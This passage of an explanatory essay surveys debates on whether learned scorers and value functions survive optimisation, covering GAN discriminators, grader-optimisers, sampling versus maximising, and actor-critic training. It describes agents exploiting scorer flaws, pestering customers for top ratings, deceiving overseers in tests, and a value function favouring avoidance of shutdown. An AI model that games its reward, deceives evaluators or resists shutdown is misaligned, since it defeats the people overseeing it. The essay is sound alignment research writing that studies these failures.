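so even a perfect search loses at most 2ε. Whether learned values would have such uniformly small errors is an empirical question. Training makes only the average error small, and the fooling images show that ordinary picture classifiers can be very wrong about some inputs. Adversarial training has reduced this problem without solving it.

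### Which picture is the most face-like?

The best-known reply to Grace was that the comparison would be reassuring only if the picture a network scored as most face-like also looked human. The people who joined the argument were thinking of different pictures.

The faces came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into pictures and a discriminator is trained to distinguish those pictures from photographs. One participant took the most face-like picture to be the one the generator produces when all its random numbers are zero, their most probable value. With the GAN StyleGAN2-ADA, this gave a normal face. The participant expected the same from diffusion models. However, Willis and colleagues searched over a diffusion-type model's noise and found only black pictures, which suggests that unusual noise can be more harmful in such models.

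Others meant the picture that the discriminator scores highest, since that is the part that evaluates faces. They predicted that this picture would look weird and inhuman, though the person who predicted this most explicitly had not tested it. The fooling images make the prediction plausible, but they came from searches against ordinary classifiers, not a GAN's discriminator.

GANs also show that optimising against a learned scorer does not have to go wrong. The generator trains to get high scores from the discriminator, yet it still learns to make normal faces because the discriminator keeps learning from the generator's latest pictures. The same participant expected the pictures to become strange if the discriminator stopped learning while the generator continued. This is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' experiments with language models, in which retraining the proxy on new outputs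 reduced over-optimisation.

A scorer may therefore not need to withstand unlimited search if its training keeps up with the search. Keeping up is easy in a GAN because the program can automatically label each picture as a photograph or a generated image. An agent's developers would need to know which plans are actually good, and they may not be able to tell.

### Sampling good plans or maximising a score

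Sceptics of generators point out that a face generator turns random numbers into faces, whereas a value function takes a state of the world and returns a score. The counterpart of a face generator would be a program that samples typical states of the world. People want a value function to select high-scoring states, and learning to produce typical faces doesn't show that a scorer will remain accurate under that selection.

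Defenders of generators think the equivalent for an agent is a program that turns random numbers into plans with good consequences. As in diffusion planners, a generator would supply realistic plans and a scorer would help it favour good ones. The agent would never search for the highest possible score, so the scorer would only have to be accurate about plans the generator is likely to produce.

Such an agent can still go wrong by choosing a realistic plan that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a shop wants to improve customer satisfaction. One per cent of the generator's plans would improve the service, 0.5 per cent would pester customers into giving top ratings, and the rest would do nothing. A scorer that learned from past ratings gives the first kind of plan a 0.90 probability of success, the second 0.95 and the third 0.001. If the agent samples a plan conditioned on success, it improves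 the service 61 per cent of the time and pesters customers 32 per cent of the time. If it instead takes the highest-scoring of 1,000 generated plans, it pesters customers 99 per cent of the time.

Both methods avoid nonsensical plans here because the generator doesn't produce any. Conditioning also limits how often the agent exploits the scorer's tendency to rate pestering highly, but it can't correct that tendency. In Bhatnagar's experiment, selection favoured plausible pictures with the wrong contents, which is some evidence that such mistakes are common.

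Sceptics expect the problem to persist even if perfectly diligent people replace the scorer, because a plan that makes the world look good to those people may be easier to find than one that makes it good. Defenders reply that developers could test agents in closed simulations, which would reveal deception. How often deception is easier than doing the job depends on the task and on how carefully someone checks the result. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model sometimes obtained hidden answers, show that deception can be easier in software tasks.

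### When one mistake is too many

A recorded conversation about Grace's essay added a difficulty that doesn't depend on search. One speaker said he would trust the face generator to draw a face even if the whole world depended on it. The other thought the right test was whether anyone would let a powerful optimiser use the network's idea of a face as its target. He thought the answer was clearly no, even though people can't see from ordinary samples what is wrong with that idea.

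He also argued that a good average isn't enough when a single error could be catastrophic. He guessed that one or two of every million generated faces would look very unrealistic. That does little harm, because someone can discard the bad picture and developers can learn from it. But if an agent makes a million independent decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

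1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

An agent that samples its actions without searching does not seek out rare errors, but over enough decisions it will still make some. Whether this is acceptable depends on the error rate, the number of decisions and whether people can undo the damage.

The first speaker had most admired the part of Grace's essay about values, but he came to see that people are much worse at judging whether an action had good consequences than at judging a picture of a face, which they do almost perfectly. For example, if a thief replaces a diamond with a copy, the room can look as though the diamond is still there. Examples labelled as good may therefore include some that only look good, and a network could learn this mistake even without any search against the network.

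### Agents that pursue high grades

Another argument is that developers shouldn't build agents that try to maximise an evaluator's output, because no learned evaluator will withstand unlimited search. Such agents are called grader-optimisers. Their main or only goal is a high rating from the grader, which is whatever rates their plans.

Suppose one child has learned to care about working hard and behaving well, while another cares only about how highly his mother would rate his behaviour. If a trick would make a mother overrate her child, the second child has a reason to look for it, but the first has no use for it.

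Someone can evaluate plans without being a grader-optimiser. A man who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is trying to have a good day. If his only aim were to find the plan he would rate as most fun, he would have reason to look for plans that exploited flaws in his own judgement.

The number of possible plans makes a grader's flaws hard to eliminate. With ten options at each of 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ plans, so a grader that badly overrates only one in 10³⁰ still overrates 10²⁰ of them. Even a group of people who could spend 5,000 years on each plan might fail, because something in a plan could impair their judgement. One critic replied that the group could spend most of that time improving its methods, then refuse to rate any plan it wasn't sure about. But an unlimited search would also find any plan that wrongly made the group feel sure.

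On this view, an agent with values of its own doesn't need a robust grader. Its values consist of many learned influences on its decisions, such as a tendency to change a plan when the change would produce more diamonds. An agent that lacks one of these influences misses some opportunities but doesn't start working against its other values. The agent would also have reason not to rate every plan and choose the highest-rated one, since it could foresee that this would often pick a plan it had overrated.

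### Does giving an agent values remove the problem?

Critics reply that the same difficulty returns when developers try to instil the values. Suppose developers reward an agent for making diamonds, but a few times they mistake a picture of a diamond for a real one. The agent may learn to favour plans that produce pictures of diamonds. If they reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent stones, it may later fill the world with quartz. In both cases, its plans would score highly by the standard it had learned but poorly by the developers' own, even though it wouldn't be fooling a grader.

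Losing one of many good influences may do little harm, but acquiring a strong wrong one could do a great deal. A grader can also tolerate small losses. If it rates plans by comparing them with a billion stored examples, removing a few will hardly change its ratings. Nor does a grader need to be perfect if the agent can't find its remaining errors. The larger proxies in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, for instance, were imperfect but withstood more optimisation than the smaller ones.

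An agent's own caution may not help either, since it protects whatever values the agent has. Critics imagine an agent that runs a huge number of diamond factories and discovers a process that cuts their costs by 0.001 per cent but adds impurities. The agent must decide whether the products still count as diamonds. With many such savings to consider, it will keep encountering borderline cases, even though it never set out to exploit its concept of a diamond.

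Some defenders of agents with values point out that people usually consider only a few plans. Choosing the best of three applies about 1.6 bits of optimisation. But if training has made an agent propose only plans from the top millionth of some earlier distribution, each plan reflects about 20 bits of optimisation before the agent compares any of them. Considering only a few plans is therefore safe only if the process that generated them is safe.

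Other defenders expect realistic agents to sample their actions instead of always taking the highest-rated one, because estimates of the distant future are too uncertain for an exact maximum to mean much. If an agent chooses between two options with probabilities proportional to exp(value/T), it picks the higher-rated one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

where Δ is the difference in estimated value and T controls the randomness. When Δ is ten times T, the agent picks the higher-rated option more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Randomness thus gives little protection against large errors, such as a flawed value function that rates avoiding shutdown far above accepting it.

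Both sides also cite humans as evidence. Defenders see them as proof that an agent can pursue values without searching through every plan. Critics note that people join cults and adopt destructive ideologies. Defenders answer that other people usually worked to persuade those who did. But some harmful ideas seem to come from sincere attempts to answer hard questions. No one in the dispute had a measurement of how often ordinary reflection leads to such ideas, or how that rate would change for an agent that thinks much more than a person does.

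Critics also worry that an agent which avoids search will lose to a competitor that uses it. Defenders of avoiding search reply that exhaustive search wastes effort, since the agent must then guard against the bad plans it finds. The evidence from planning partly supports each side, because search gives an agent an advantage only while its evaluator remains informative. Sobal and colleagues' planner was the only method that reliably solved unfamiliar mazes, but Tian and colleagues found that longer searches could make plans worse.

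### Can a generator search internally?

Sampling from a generator involves no explicit search, but the network might still search internally. Millidge thought this unlikely because one pass through the network has a fixed number of steps. Critics replied that nobody knows what structure such a search would need, and that language models are already quite good at imitating people who pursue goals. Language models can learn to fit a line to examples in their input, and they may do so with an internal procedure similar to gradient descent.

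The limit on steps makes some searches difficult. Four choices with 30 options each give 810,000 possible sequences. A network that answers in one pass would have to compare many of them in parallel or ignore most of them. A language model that writes out its reasoning avoids this limit because it can evaluate one sequence, record the result and go on to the next.

A generator can search internally without producing unusual outputs. A network that looks ahead to predict a human chess player's next move still produces human-like moves, and its developers can check this on ordinary positions. The danger is that the network might search using a goal that produces human-like behaviour in training but different actions elsewhere. Some defenders of imitation consider this unlikely because training pushes an imitator to be indistinguishable from people. Very few people would accept human extinction,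 so an imitator that accepted it would be imitating them very poorly.

That argument assumes that the imitation stays accurate in situations unlike any in the data. Cohen and colleagues showed that a predictor may be unable to rule out bad behaviour in such situations. The grandmaster-level chess network that plays without explicit search doesn't settle the matter, because its strong play could come from recognising patterns, looking ahead internally or both. To find out, researchers would have to study the calculations inside the network, for example by testing whether interfering with its representation of a later move changes its next move.

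### Does an actor absorb its critic's errors?

Many agents learn from a scorer during training but don't use it afterwards. In actor-critic training, a policy called the actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates future reward. Once training ends, the actor can work without the critic.

Suppose an agent gets rewards for earning money, and its critic would rate counterfeit money as highly as real money. Some defenders argue that this error would be harmless if the agent had never made counterfeit money in training, because the critic would never have had a chance to reward it for doing so. The actor, they say, would have learned to do things that led to rewards in the past, such as finishing tasks, and training would not have especially pushed it to look for whatever the critic might overrate.

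Opponents reply that the critic's training signal contains information about the critic's errors, which the actor may learn. A capable agent can also extend what it has learned. If it can think of opening a printing shop to earn money, it can also think of counterfeiting money. Defenders accept that the agent would think of this plan but doubt that it would want to carry it out.

The details of training matter here, although one defender thought they made almost no difference. Take a simple policy that assigns each action a a number θ_a and chooses it with probability π(a) proportional to exp(θ_a). The slope of the critic's average score J is

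∂J/∂θ_a = π(a) × (Q(a) − V)

where Q(a) is the critic's score for the action and V is the policy's average score. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance and scores 100 above average, its slope is only 0.0001. A common action, with a probability of 0.5 and a score 1 above average, has a slope of 0.5. Training therefore almost ignores the overrated action while it remains rare, which supports the defenders. But the slope grows as the action becomes more common, and is already about 1 when its probability reaches 1 per cent.

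Other methods let the actor follow the critic's slope directly. If an action is a continuous quantity, such as a motor's force, and the policy computes it as a = μ_θ(s) in state s, the update follows

∇_θ Q(s, μ_θ(s)) = (∂Q/∂a) × ∇_θ μ_θ(s)

This is a form of gradient ascent on the critic during training. It moves the action towards nearby actions that the critic scores higher, even if the agent has never tried them, so the actor can learn the critic's errors without first encountering them by chance.

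One participant similarly predicted that a generator of possible futures would learn to produce adversarial inputs if developers added a non-robust utility score to its training reward. He expected it to be much safer to train the generator only to be realistic and then choose among its samples.

Experiments confirm that an actor trained against a scorer can learn to exploit the scorer's errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, language models over-optimised a proxy reward model through reinforcement learning, and they didn't need to consult it while writing their answers.

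But the language models could sample the overrated kinds of answer during training and receive rewards for them, whereas the agent had never made the counterfeit money. A closer test would give a critic a known error about a situation that never occurs in training, then put the trained actor in that situation. Comparing actors trained by the two methods above would show whether following the critic's slope makes them more likely to exploit the error.
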